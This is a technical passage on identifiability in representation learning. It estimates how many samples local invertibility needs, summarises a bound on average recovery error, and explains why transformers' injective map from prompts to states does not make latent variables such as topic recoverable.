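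The number of samples needed becomes prohibitive with many latents. Suppose ten latents fill the unit cube, L = 1 and s is at least 0.1 at every sample. Each sample then covers a ball of radius 0.1, and a regular grid of such samples needs 16 points along each axis, or about a trillion in total. Such a grid would still establish only local invertibility.

Nguyen and Fu bound the average recovery error when the conditions hold at N latent points instead of everywhere. The bound shrinks roughly like 1/√N if the class of encoders is limited. The theorem assumes limits on how fast the mixing function and the encoder can change. It also assumes that neighbourhoods around the N points form a connected set with enough of the probability, and that training reaches the optimum throughout that set. The theorem needs these assumptions to cover the space between the points, and some of them concern the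 unknown mixing function f. The bound also applies only to the average error, which rare collisions barely affect.

### Distinct prompts and distinct states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) applies the word *injective* to a different map, the one from prompts to the internal states of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. It shows that different prompts almost surely lead to different states. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their states is an analytic function of the network's weights, so unless it is zero for all weights, it is zero only on a set of weights with volume zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the union of these exceptional sets also has volume zero.

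The argument relies on the inputs being discrete. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that typical language models are not invertible on arbitrary inputs, because operations such as normalisation and attention can give different inputs the same output. It calls the models invertible only on the restricted set of inputs they receive.

An encoder can give every prompt a distinct state without recovering the latent variables. For example, one can number all prompts and represent prompt k by the fractional part of kθ. For almost every θ, different prompts get different values, but these values do not reflect topic, tone or anything else about the text in an accessible way. Some values are also so close together that a small error would confuse unrelated prompts. If a prompt determines its topic, any injective code for the prompt also determines the topic,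 because one can decode the prompt first. The theorem about language models involves no mixing function and no Jacobian with respect to latents, so it gives no reason to interpret a direction in the state as the topic.
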